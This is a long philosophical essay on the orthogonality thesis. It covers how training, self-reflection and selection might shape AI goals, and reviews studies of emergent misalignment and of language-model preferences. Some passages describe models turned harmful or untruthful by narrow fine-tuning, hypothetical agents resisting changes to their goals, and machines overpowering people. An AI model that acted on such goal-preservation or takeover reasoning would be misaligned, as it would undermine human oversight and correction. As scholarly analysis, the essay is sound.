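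Retrained models seem to keep most of their intelligence. The fine-tuned models in Puri and Prakash's study lost only about five points on a general benchmark. However, Domingues and colleagues warn that the usual tests can mistake lost ability for misalignment, and the irrelevant code that some of Vaugrante's models produced is a sign of damage. These experiments also provide little evidence about more capable systems. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently led to wider misconduct only in open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. If links are more tightly connected to each other in larger models, single links may vary less freely at the levels of intelligence that the thesis is about. But training on other bad examples, such as bad medical advice, leads to wider misconduct in much smaller models too, so size may matter less than the kind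 of example.

The trivia models bear on Railton's conjecture that responsiveness to evidence and responsiveness to ethical considerations have a common source. Training on eight hundred wrong answers to trivia questions made GPT-4.1 more harmful, and training on insecure code made GPT-4o less truthful as well as less kind. Truthfulness and decency appear to be linked in these models. But a model that tells a user something false without believing it may still track the evidence as well as before, and it would have to in order to deceive people reliably. Railton's conjecture would gain real support if training a model to behave badly also made it worse at finding things out for itself.

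If the bundles come from human writing, they also affect which goals are easy to produce. Generally malicious characters are familiar in that writing, and a few thousand examples can bring out such a character. A mind that judges soundly, treats people decently in every other respect and devotes itself to paperclips would need a combination of links that hardly any character in the training text has. These experiments don't show that such a mind is impossible, but a trainer would probably have to build it deliberately, using examples chosen to separate links that usually change together.

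## An agent that can judge and change its own links

Training may not permanently settle a machine's links between judgment and action. A capable agent could examine its links, judge one unjustified, and change it. If every capable agent did this, trainers could give machines any links they liked, but the machines would later replace those links. The reply from learned links would then hold only for machines that had not yet examined their links.

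Take the accounting program with a link weight of −1, which keeps quiet about the overcharge because it judges silence wrong, and suppose it can now edit its own weights. Its moral judgment is accurate, so it judges that the weight should be 1. Whether it acts on that judgment depends on another link, from judging a link unjustified to changing it. Let v be the strength of this revising link, and suppose each edit changes w according to

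new w = w + v × (1 − w).

If v is 0.5, w rises from −1 to 0, then to 0.5 and 0.75, and reaches about 0.94 after five edits. If v is 0, w stays at −1, however well the program can explain what is wrong with that value. If v is −0.5, w falls to −2, then to −3.5, and keeps falling.

The program might also judge that v is unjustified, but it would need another link to act on that judgment. This is the same regress as with Carroll's tortoise, and a program with finitely many links can't continue it forever. It must either have a link that it uses to revise others but never revises, or use some of its links to review themselves.

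When a program uses a link to decide whether to change that same link, the outcome can depend on the starting value of w. Suppose v is removed and the program scores an edit to w like any other act. Suppose also that resetting w to 1 gets the same ratings as reporting the overcharge, and leaving w alone gets the same ratings as silence. The program will then make the edit only if w is already above 0.057, the threshold for reporting. A program that starts at 0.1 resets w to 1, while one that starts at 0.05 stays there. The program at −1 also leaves w alone, because it judges that the edit would be right and a negative w counts that judgment against making the edit.

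Something similar happens if an agent's many links jointly determine which of them it changes. Suppose an agent has ten moral links of equal strength, and six of them point toward what it judges right. When it judges that it ought to repair the other four, the six outweigh them and it does. If only four point toward what it judges right, the other six move it to reverse those four. Philosophers call the state people reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until they fit together "reflective equilibrium", and a common worry is that people who start with different views may reach different equilibria.

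In this model, agents converge through reflection as long as they start on the same side of a threshold. The identical links assumed in conditional convergence aren't necessary. This helps a trainer who gets most of the links right, but makes things worse for one who gets most of them wrong.

A capable agent needs a link between judging that an action is the best means to its ends and taking that action. This link would lead the agent to repair any other link that it judged a bad means to its ends. An objector might hope that the agent would therefore repair its moral links too, but a reversed moral link helps set the agent's ends and isn't a bad means to the ends it sets.

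### Two agents and four pills

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's interest in keeping its final goals. He thinks this interest is in one sense more basic than survival, because software that can copy itself and switch bodies has little reason to care about any one copy. The interest doesn't extend to subgoals, which an agent will change whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals.

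In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder because he judges that desire by the values he has before taking it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point about a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is which would lead to more paperclips.

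One agent might want only paperclips, while another has the fixed aim of doing whatever it finds good and currently thinks making paperclips is good.

| Pill | Wants only paperclips | Wants whatever is good |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it want thumbtacks | Refuses | Refuses |
| Makes its pursuit of paperclips permanent | Takes it | Refuses if it might be mistaken |
| Makes it stop caring what is good | Has nothing to lose | Refuses |
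| Makes it want people to flourish, once it has learned that this is what is good | Refuses | Takes it if it needs to |

The agents differ most over the pill that makes their present goal permanent. Suppose the good-seeking agent is 60% confident that paperclips are what is good and 40% confident that human flourishing is. If it takes the pill, it has a 60% chance of spending its life on the right goal. If further inquiry would settle the question, waiting raises that chance to nearly 100%. The paperclip agent gains nothing by waiting, because no discovery about what is good would change what it wants.

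Arbital contrasts goals with beliefs in a way that fits these two agents well. An agent that believes the sky is green won't simply rewrite itself to believe it is blue, but it has reason to check a sensor and let the reading change its belief, because it knows the reading depends on the sky's colour. A paperclip maximiser has no such reason to let a sensor reading decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, since it wouldn't expect that to produce more of them. The good-seeking agent treats its goals the way both agents treat their beliefs.

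The good-seeking agent would still refuse to stop caring about what is good, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the murder pill. So its final goal could be described as staying the same while the agent learns what that goal requires. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* describes a similar agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When someone proves the conjecture, the agent changes what it does but does not need to rewrite its goals. Likewise, the good-seeking agent revises its judgment-driven goals but keeps the link that makes them judgment-driven.

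Gandhi's reason for refusing a pill that would make him want to kill doesn't favour the link from judging something good to pursuing it over any other link. An agent that pursues whatever it judges bad would also change its goals as its judgments improved, and would refuse a pill that made it pursue the good. An agent with no link between its moral judgments and its actions is the easiest to repair, because it has no objection to acquiring one and would take the pill for a small payment.

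The paperclip agent may sometimes change its final goal too, though not because it has judged paperclips pointless. Bostrom lists several reasons an agent might do this. It might drop part of a goal that takes a lot of storage and rarely matters, or it might want to become an agent motivated by compassion, or to show possible partners that it will keep its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* develops the case about partners. A machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well, but she can foresee that once she has done so, it will gain nothing by giving her the reward. If it visibly makes itself care about keeping promises, she can trust it, and it may end up with more paperclips.

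These changes can eventually give an agent a goal it would originally have hated. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their new goal the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser has approved every step and now wants there to be no paperclips. It could have protected itself by making the first change on the condition that it would never make later changes it would originally have rejected. But partners who knew that it could easily return to its old goal would trust it less.

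### Whether an odd mind needs a blind spot

Yudkowsky states the orthogonality thesis in two strengths on Arbital. According to the weak form, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, an agent that pursues it exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. According to the strong form, this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, or have "any weird defects of reflectivity". The only difficulty in building it, beyond that of building any intelligent agent, is whatever difficulty there is in working out how to get paperclips. (Some goals are intractable for everyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.)

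Yudkowsky also says what would refute the strong form. Suppose a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could keep that goal only if a defect stopped it from realising how pointless they are. A machine that aliens paid to make paperclips wouldn't need the defect, so it could be more intelligent and make more of them. Yudkowsky doesn't let defenders save the thesis by definition. It would count against the thesis if the question "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing this?" were especially hard to answer for every goal except kindness.

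Arbital's paperclip maximiser passes this test easily because it makes no judgments about what is worthwhile, so it has nothing to hide from itself. The test is harder for the agents in the reply from learned links because they make such judgments.

If v is 0, the accounting program with w = −1 can examine its own workings, judge its moral link unjustified, and stay as it is. It has no false beliefs and doesn't need to avoid any subject. A person in this condition would probably suffer, but nothing in the program's design makes the conflict reduce its ability. If v is 0.5, the program can keep its reversed link only by never examining it, because otherwise a few edits would repair it. This is a defect of reflectivity, and probably a serious one, because a machine that can't inspect how it makes decisions will be worse at finding its own errors and designing its successors.

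So the strong form is most plausible for minds whose links are odd at every level, including the links they use to revise other links. It fails for a mind that has one odd link but is otherwise disposed to repair links it judges unjustified. Such a mind would be the least likely to keep its odd link, and the results from the retrained language models suggested that a trainer would have to work deliberately to produce one.

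Stability under Gandhi's reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent can become powerful. Anton Geraschenko makes this objection in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* with the example of circular preferences. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has its original drink and three pennies less. It might refuse to change these preferences, but anyone who noticed them could take all its money. A reversed moral link doesn't expose an agent to this trick, but the example shows that a stable agent isn't necessarily competent.

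Yudkowsky answers with formal work on agents that reason about their successors and keep their goals as they rewrite themselves. The designs leave the choice of goal completely open. According to Arbital, however, as of early 2017 their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. At that rate, a statement of size 10 could take about 2 to the power of 1,024 steps. The designs show that self-reflection doesn't rule out odd goals in principle, but they are little evidence of what a machine practical enough to run would do.

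Arbital reports that Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable under reflection in powerful machines of realistic size. One possible reason is that a machine retraining parts of itself can check them only against its own sense data, so only goals about sense data would last. This would refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis without helping the objector, because kindness might be one of the goals that would not last.

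### Orthogonality over all designs and within one

The AI theorist Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite "diagonal" view, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which intelligence improves, and values, which it leaves alone. Many parts of a mind function partly as beliefs and partly as values, and these parts change as the mind becomes more intelligent without ending up the same in every mind.

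One of her arguments is that we can redescribe the same behaviour with different beliefs and values. A standard decision-maker picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of a possible world w and U is how much the agent values the result of a in that world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Raise the probability of one to ⅔, lower the other to ⅓, and halve every value in the world that has become more likely. Every action's total is now exactly ⅔ of what it was, so the agent still chooses the same action. Taylor infers that if strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, it is implausible for values too. She regards this as one of her weaker arguments, and it is open to the answer that one of the two descriptions may fit the agent's inner workings better.

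Her argument from changing concepts is stronger. A goal refers to things in the world, and a more intelligent agent has a different account of what exists. Geraschenko asked whether a paperclip maximiser would interpret the word "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. The agent can translate its old goal into its new concepts as faithfully as possible, but two equally faithful agents might translate it differently. Learning would then change both agents' goals without making them converge. The good-seeking agent has the same problem, since it must keep track of what counts as good while its concepts change.

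Taylor takes her main model of a limited reasoner from logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a betting market among programs. The procedure may settle on any probability for a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted, but it keeps adjusting that probability to fit its others. If an agent's links behaved like this, they would change after training but would not end up the same in every agent. Taylor guesses, very roughly, that values are only about three degrees away from the diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what this figure measures.

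She also argues that orthogonality may hold over all possible designs and still fail within almost every particular one. Her example is an agent that learns to play Minecraft, a game in which winning takes a long series of steps. If a developer rewards the agent only for beating the game, it fails. If the developer also rewards exploring and collecting resources, the agent is much more likely to win, even though winning is no longer its only source of reward, so some goals are "smarter" than others for this kind of learner. Suppose victory takes 20 steps and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of getting each right. It would earn the reward for winning in about one game in 10²⁰, but could earn a reward for the first step in about one game in ten.

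Yudkowsky's thesis allows for designs like this, and Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, an idealised agent that can care only about its own sense data. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) adds a reason why actual systems might fall short. An agent trained end to end on one reward learns only what that reward makes relevant, and can't later recover what it ignored. To be ready for any goal, it would have to learn and store a great deal that its current goal doesn't need. A commenter replies that the thesis doesn't require agents with different goals to be otherwise identical. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but what developers will build also depends on what they know how to train.

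The Minecraft example doesn't favour moral links, however. Exploring and gathering resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, so rewarding them makes it a better player. To threaten higher-level orthogonality in the same way, someone would need an architecture in which a machine is more capable if its moral judgments move it toward the good.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models come close to this. An intelligence separate from all values would face too many options to search, but language models can tell what is relevant because they learn human values along with human knowledge. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. But a model could know what people find relevant without being moved by what they find right. In the retraining experiments, conduct could change a great deal with little loss of general ability. The paper also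 holds that language models take their goals from users and have no drive to maintain themselves. If so, they have no interest in protecting their links between judgment and action, and reflection would do little to preserve or repair the links that training had left.

### Selection among goals

Even if odd goals survive an agent's own reflection, they might not survive competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but denies that a self-improving machine would stay bound to a trivial goal from its training. It argues that agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open will outcompete those that value paperclips. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Nick Land, who held that agency tends toward the drives for self-preservation, resources and greater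 ability, whatever goal it began with.

The argument rests on the disadvantages of having a trivial goal. A machine devoted to paperclips has to keep its concept of a paperclip stable as its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep treating paperclips as all that matters after learning that they became its goal by accident, and it has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. Rivals that pursue power directly have none of these disadvantages.

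The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and power for as long as they are useful. The essay accepts this but argues that it doesn't determine which agents win in the long run, since even a small disadvantage matters if the contest lasts. Suppose two kinds of agent begin in equal numbers, and the kind with trivial goals grows 1% less in each round. Its share falls to 47% after ten rounds, 27% after a hundred, and less than 1% after five hundred. If one agent takes control of everything in the tenth round, it is almost as likely to have a trivial goal as not.

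The essay recognises that an early winner is its most serious problem. It answers that the winner would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. But a paperclip maximiser without rivals can be as intelligent as these tasks require and still devote all its remaining resources to paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* similarly finds no reason for a machine to change its goals if it is by far the most powerful agent, some reason if it has a few strong rivals, and overwhelming reason if falling slightly behind means death.

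Critics of the selection argument also say that it attacks a claim nobody makes. They are right that the strong form, as Yudkowsky words it, concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and does not predict that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. But people do use the thesis to predict what goals real machines will have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also criticizes this use, and the selection argument is a reasonable answer to it.

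It is less clear that selection favours intelligence. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that ants are very successful, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the cosmos, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Other critics add that thinking uses energy, so selection also removes intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. Once no better technology remained to be discovered, the winners might be probes just intelligent enough to copy themselves and spread.

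The essay lists findings that would count against it, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. Language models already offer some evidence. Emergent misalignment fits the essay's claim that narrow targets tend to spread, but the models moved toward a familiar kind of villainy rather than a love of intelligence, and they hadn't been reflecting on or rewriting themselves.

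Whatever selection favours, the survivors would share goals because the other agents are gone, and not, as the objector expects, because capable agents see the same truths. In the extreme case that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* describes, competing machines give up nearly everything they valued in order to influence one another, and those that refuse die, even though all of them might judge this a terrible waste.

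### What remains of "could have been otherwise"

None of this refutes the reply as a claim about logical possibility. A machine with v = 0 can judge its links unjustified and still keep them, and a machine without rivals faces no selection. The selection essay grants that strange minds can exist, and Taylor's point about architectures doesn't rule out a design that would accept any goal.

Training can produce a given set of links only if the trainer chooses an architecture that can learn them and also shapes the links the machine will use to revise the rest. If a trainer reverses one moral link in an otherwise decent machine, the machine may change it back.

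This weakens the claim about likelihood most. If reflection pulls mixed sets of links toward one side or the other, fewer sets will last than training could produce. Competition may reduce the number further. Arbital calls the extreme case "pragmatic inevitability", meaning that almost every way people could feasibly build an advanced machine leads to the same goal. Nothing here comes close to establishing that. The two-sided thresholds in the accounting program suggest at least two lasting outcomes, one of them very bad, and which side a machine starts on still depends on its training. Only a comparison of actual models could show whether developers' methods put most machines on the same side.

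Whether an agent keeps an odd link depends on the links that lead it to revise itself, which the reply says training can vary. The agent keeps the odd link if these revising links are missing or are odd in the same direction, and otherwise tends to lose it. The objector can therefore rely on reflection to correct a badly trained machine only if training has already given the machine a working link from "this is unjustified" to "change it".

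## Larger language models whose preferences grow alike

If developers already give most machines similar links between judgment and action, reflection could make those machines' goals more alike, even though training could have produced different links. The objector to the orthogonality thesis makes a stronger claim, expecting intelligence itself to make goals converge. For that to happen, capable reasoners must reach the same judgments and be motivated by them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies a similar test to people with power, which it calls "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Accuracy is a separate requirement because machines could all agree on a false view and act on it.

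### Why ideal reasoners might agree

In a well-known argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational agents would end up wanting the same things for their own sake. He expected people's beliefs about what is desirable to converge as they tested them against arguments and gave up those the arguments didn't support. Since rationality requires desires to fit such beliefs, the desires of fully rational agents would converge too. This had to be true of every possible rational agent, because if everyone alive just happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident.

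Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now thinks the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and find grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, and both views are coherent. Smith could not say which of them falls short of the ideal without already knowing what is desirable, which he had wanted the agreement of ideal reasoners to settle.

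Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. We can rank parasites by how well they feed off their hosts, and Smith thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. An agent with only its own assorted desires is unreliable, because its later self may want something incompatible and other agents may get in its way. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere. They could also want anything else, such as to make paperclips, provided they still helped people and didn't interfere with them.

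If a superintelligence were ideal in Smith's sense, even this limited agreement would make it much safer. But an agent becomes more reliable when others don't want to interfere with it, and it is less clear how its own wish to leave them alone makes it more reliable. Smith deals with this by having ideal agents live among other ideal agents, whereas a superintelligence would live among us and could get much the same reliability by overpowering us. Smith objects that domination fails in nearby possible situations where the agent is weaker, but for a powerful enough machine, those situations may not be very near.

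A moral realist can argue that a machine able to take over the world would have to master calculus and other subjects that nobody learns by observation alone. If general reasoning also leads to moral truths, it would be strange for the machine to miss only those. We can imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but we don't expect the most brilliant scientists to reject it. On this view, Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays would see, if he reasoned well enough, that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. A paperclip maximiser would similarly see that paperclips have no special value.

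The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Someone who rejects a theorem will eventually contradict something else she accepts, but Parfit's man has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar. If reasoning mainly makes views more coherent, people who start with different views may end up with different coherent ones, as Shinger and Shcanlon did. A realist can answer that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths, but even if it does, the machine would need a link from what it grasped to what it did.

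### Similar rankings in larger models

Language models offer a way to check whether more capable reasoners agree. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias toward one letter.

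They then fitted each model's choices with a Thurstonian formula, which treats the utility of an outcome (how much the model values it) as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. If the means differ by only 0.2, it chooses x about 58% of the time.

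The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences, like the earlier example with tea, coffee and juice, became rare, with a probability below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of every pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose substantially with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and as scores rose, utilities varied less among models of similar ability. The trend held across model families.

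This looks like what the objector predicts, but the questions were about what a model would prefer, and preferring a kayak to ten dollars is not a moral judgment. The preferences don't look like moral discoveries either, since GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models grow alike because they learn from overlapping text.

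They also showed that training can change these rankings. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles drawn from the US census. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In answers to open-ended questions, it named its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. Training therefore changed the model's rankings but mostly preserved their weak connection to its open-ended answers.

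### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, kept the same preferences when the questions changed superficially. The models' preference rankings barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, or placed them in long software logs.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let models answer that they were indifferent, and the finding about lives in different countries did not replicate. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human answers. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes always choose "A",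 or always "B", whichever order the options come in, and took this to be a way of expressing indifference. If so, averaging over both orders is sensible, but small leanings in near-ties can still add up to an exchange rate between lives that the model's answers would not support if it could decline to choose.

*PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book travel for users, suggests that some preferences are more stable. Changing the format of the options affected how decisively a model chose, and therefore how much money it would pay for quality, but didn't reverse what it favoured.

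A harder test is whether a model prefers outcomes that offer more of its stated values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, with each version increasing the feature that made the outcome worth choosing. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose the stronger versions at least as often as the weaker ones. The test was strict, counting even one drop across the versions as a failure.

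| GPT-5.4 version | Ladders in order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, which counts against one of Mazeika's main conclusions. Every version became more coherent when given time to reason, which is somewhat encouraging for the realist. But Shinger and Shcanlon are both coherent and still disagree, so more coherence doesn't have to mean more agreement.

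### Preferences that don't motivate

The objection also requires that these preferences influence what the models do. In Mazeika's open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is not very different from answering "A" or "B".

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They measured the preference rankings of seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model ranked high or something it ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which cause each one supported. They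 preferred the entry written for the high-ranked cause 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

The models could have written better, because when the prompt urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. They wrote worse for harmful causes, whose entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So rankings that nobody had trained the models to work for did not detectably affect their effort, but an aversion that training had probably instilled did. We would expect this if the reply from learned links is right, though writing quality is only one kind of conduct.

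### Four explanations of the similarity

Similar answers can have at least four causes, and only one of them would help the objector.

| Explanation | Why larger models would look alike | What should separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | They absorb the same human writing more thoroughly | Pretraining on different writing |
| Shared fine-tuning aims | Developers reward much the same conduct | Rewarding opposed conduct |
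| Better reasoning | They get closer to the same correct answers | Nothing, once they reason well enough |
| Measuring method | Their answers contain less noise, or share a habit of answering | Asking in several ways and correcting for noise |

Noise alone could produce a trend like Mazeika's. Suppose two small models have identical underlying preferences, but these account for only 40% of the variation in their measured utilities, and the rest comes from unrelated quirks. The measured utilities will then have a correlation of 0.4. If the share is 90% in two larger models with those same preferences, the correlation will be 0.9. Researchers can correct for this by measuring each model twice with different wording. Mazeika's checks of this kind used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the trend also depends on much smaller models. Even if noise explains the whole trend, something else must explain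 why the underlying preferences were alike from the start.

Agreement between models doesn't require better reasoning, because it also occurs where no answer is better than another. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) prompted 105 models to name one item from each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers for any word. The models' answers were more concentrated on a few items than people's were in 18 of the 20 categories compared.

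Newer models also agree with each other more. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers pick out of a text. Agreement rose from 0.056 between two 2024 models to 0.178 between two 2026 models, which is 4.4 times the agreement between two readers. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but stopped at the level that readers reach with each other. A model that had found exactly what readers have in common should agree with each reader more than two readers agree with each other, because each reader also has quirks of their own. So the extra agreement among models probably doesn't come entirely from insight into what readers value.

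Moral questions may be different, since some answers to them are presumably better than others. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to people and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Pairs of these models agreed on 91.2% of verdicts, and pairs of people on 88.1%. The models also gave more similar reasons. When judging everyday acts wrong, the overlap in the principles cited was 0.69 among models, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.42 among people and 0.35 between people and models. The models' reasons might well differ from ours in this way if the models were all approaching the moral truth, but also if they had simply learned the same style of moral explanation. Larger models didn't reliably agree more with people. One family of open models agreed with the human majority more often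 when it grew from 12 to 27 billion parameters, while another hardly changed.

Models respond differently to pressure on moral and factual questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports a measure that equals 1 when pressure moves models toward right and wrong answers equally well. Nine models scored 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Letting GPT-4o reason at length raised the rate at which it gave in to a bad appeal to moral authority from a baseline of 10% to 56%. The realist needs moral reasoning to lead toward the truth, and in this test it did not, though GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better.

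The case for shared data is stronger. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can form moral categories from large amounts of text without any training aimed at morality. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how far fine-tuning can push a model away from what it learned in pretraining. They taught a base model to answer instructions and included one odd metaphor on each of several topics, such as time as a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still called it a river in 48% of answers, and it adopted none of the food metaphors. By contrast, one example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common. In a separate test with time alone, however, the model learned the odd metaphor after five to seven repetitions. The defaults come from pretraining, but a trainer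 can override them with enough repetition.

Fine-tuning can also make models' preferences more alike. In three open training pipelines, Parikh found that the largest step toward the common answers came when developers first trained the models on example conversations, and that lightly trained models were among the least conformist. This is compatible with Fortier and colleagues' results, since fine-tuning can bring out an existing default. Models do differ when their developers have different aims. According to *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave respect for copyright and political sensitivity a high priority, while Grok-4 did not. Yet large similarities remain across companies. In the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, models from 2026 built by several companies choose between pairs of famous people, companies and countries, and Parikh describes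 their rankings as nearly identical.

Shared data and shared fine-tuning probably explain most of the similarity, and the method probably accounts for some of it too. Better reasoning may also make the models' preferences on moral questions more similar, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

### An experiment with opposed links

Researchers could isolate it by giving models opposite links between judgment and action, then making the models more capable. They would start with copies of one model, pretrained on the same text, and place them in a simulated town. They would reward half the copies for doing what they judge good for the townspeople and the other half for doing what they judge bad. All the copies would earn a separate reward for judging correctly, so that training changed their links but not their judgments. The cases would have to vary enough to rule out shortcuts like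 the accounting program's accidental aversion to profit.

Next, researchers would train every copy on mathematics, programming and planning, with no moral content, and keep testing its judgments separately from its choices. The invented figures below show how the results could differ.

| Share of choices that help the townspeople | Copies rewarded for helping | Copies rewarded for harming |
|---|---|---|
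| Before the capability training | 90% | 10% |
| Afterwards, if the links survive | 90% | 10% |
| Afterwards, if better reasoning corrects the links | 90% | 85% |
| Afterwards, if later training wears the links away | 55% | 45% |

Only the result in the third row would support the objection. In the last row the two groups also converge, but only because both have lost the links they learned. To test whether greater capability caused that loss, another group of copies should get the same amount of extra training on material that doesn't make them more capable. If their links fade too, capability isn't the cause.

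To test whether shared data explains the agreement among today's models, researchers would pretrain other models on separate collections of writing with different moral outlooks, then give them all the same rewards. If their moral judgments grew closer as they became more capable, better reasoning would be the likelier explanation. If their judgments stayed apart, the agreement among today's models would seem to result from shared training data. Every test should use several formats, allow indifference as an answer, and correct for noise.

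A lasting gap between the copies with opposed links would support higher-level orthogonality only up to the level of ability they reached. An objector could still argue that the gap would close at higher levels. But if the gap closed steadily as ability rose, and didn't close in the control group, that would be strong evidence against higher-level orthogonality.

### Goals that name something still to be discovered

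Some people expect machines to converge even if the orthogonality thesis is true, provided that the machines have the right kind of goal. A machine that aims to improve human wellbeing must learn what wellbeing is to do it well, whereas one that aims to make paperclips has little to learn about what counts as success. According to the thesis, a machine could have almost any final goal, but a rational machine can't believe whatever it likes about what its goal involves. Machines that aim to improve wellbeing would therefore investigate the same property and, if they investigated well, reach the same answer.

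Not every example supports this. Suppose a developer tells a machine to maximise humanity's long-run economic productivity, and the machine considers forced labour. It might learn from history and psychology that coerced workers rarely innovate and that coercive systems tend to collapse, and so reject the plan. But it would then value freedom only as a means to productivity. If some form of coercion turned out to be more productive, the same goal would give the machine a reason to use it.

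Wellbeing is a better example, because the machine learns what its goal is from what it discovers. The machine resembles the agent that wants whatever is good and would refuse a pill that permanently fixed its current opinion of what is good. This kind of goal helps developers, who don't have to define wellbeing correctly in advance and can hope that the machine will correct their mistakes.

Convergence still requires the machines to have the same links and make the same judgments. Their judgments might differ because "wellbeing" may not name a single property. Philosophers have identified it with pleasure and with getting what one wants, among other things. A machine that learned the word from patients' reports of their moods and one that learned it from doctors' records of their health might investigate two different properties. In that case, more research would not make their judgments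 agree.

Inquiry does not create the link either. A machine trained to reduce wellbeing has as much reason to find out what wellbeing is as one trained to increase it, and like the accounting program with the reversed link, it would do more harm as its judgments improved.
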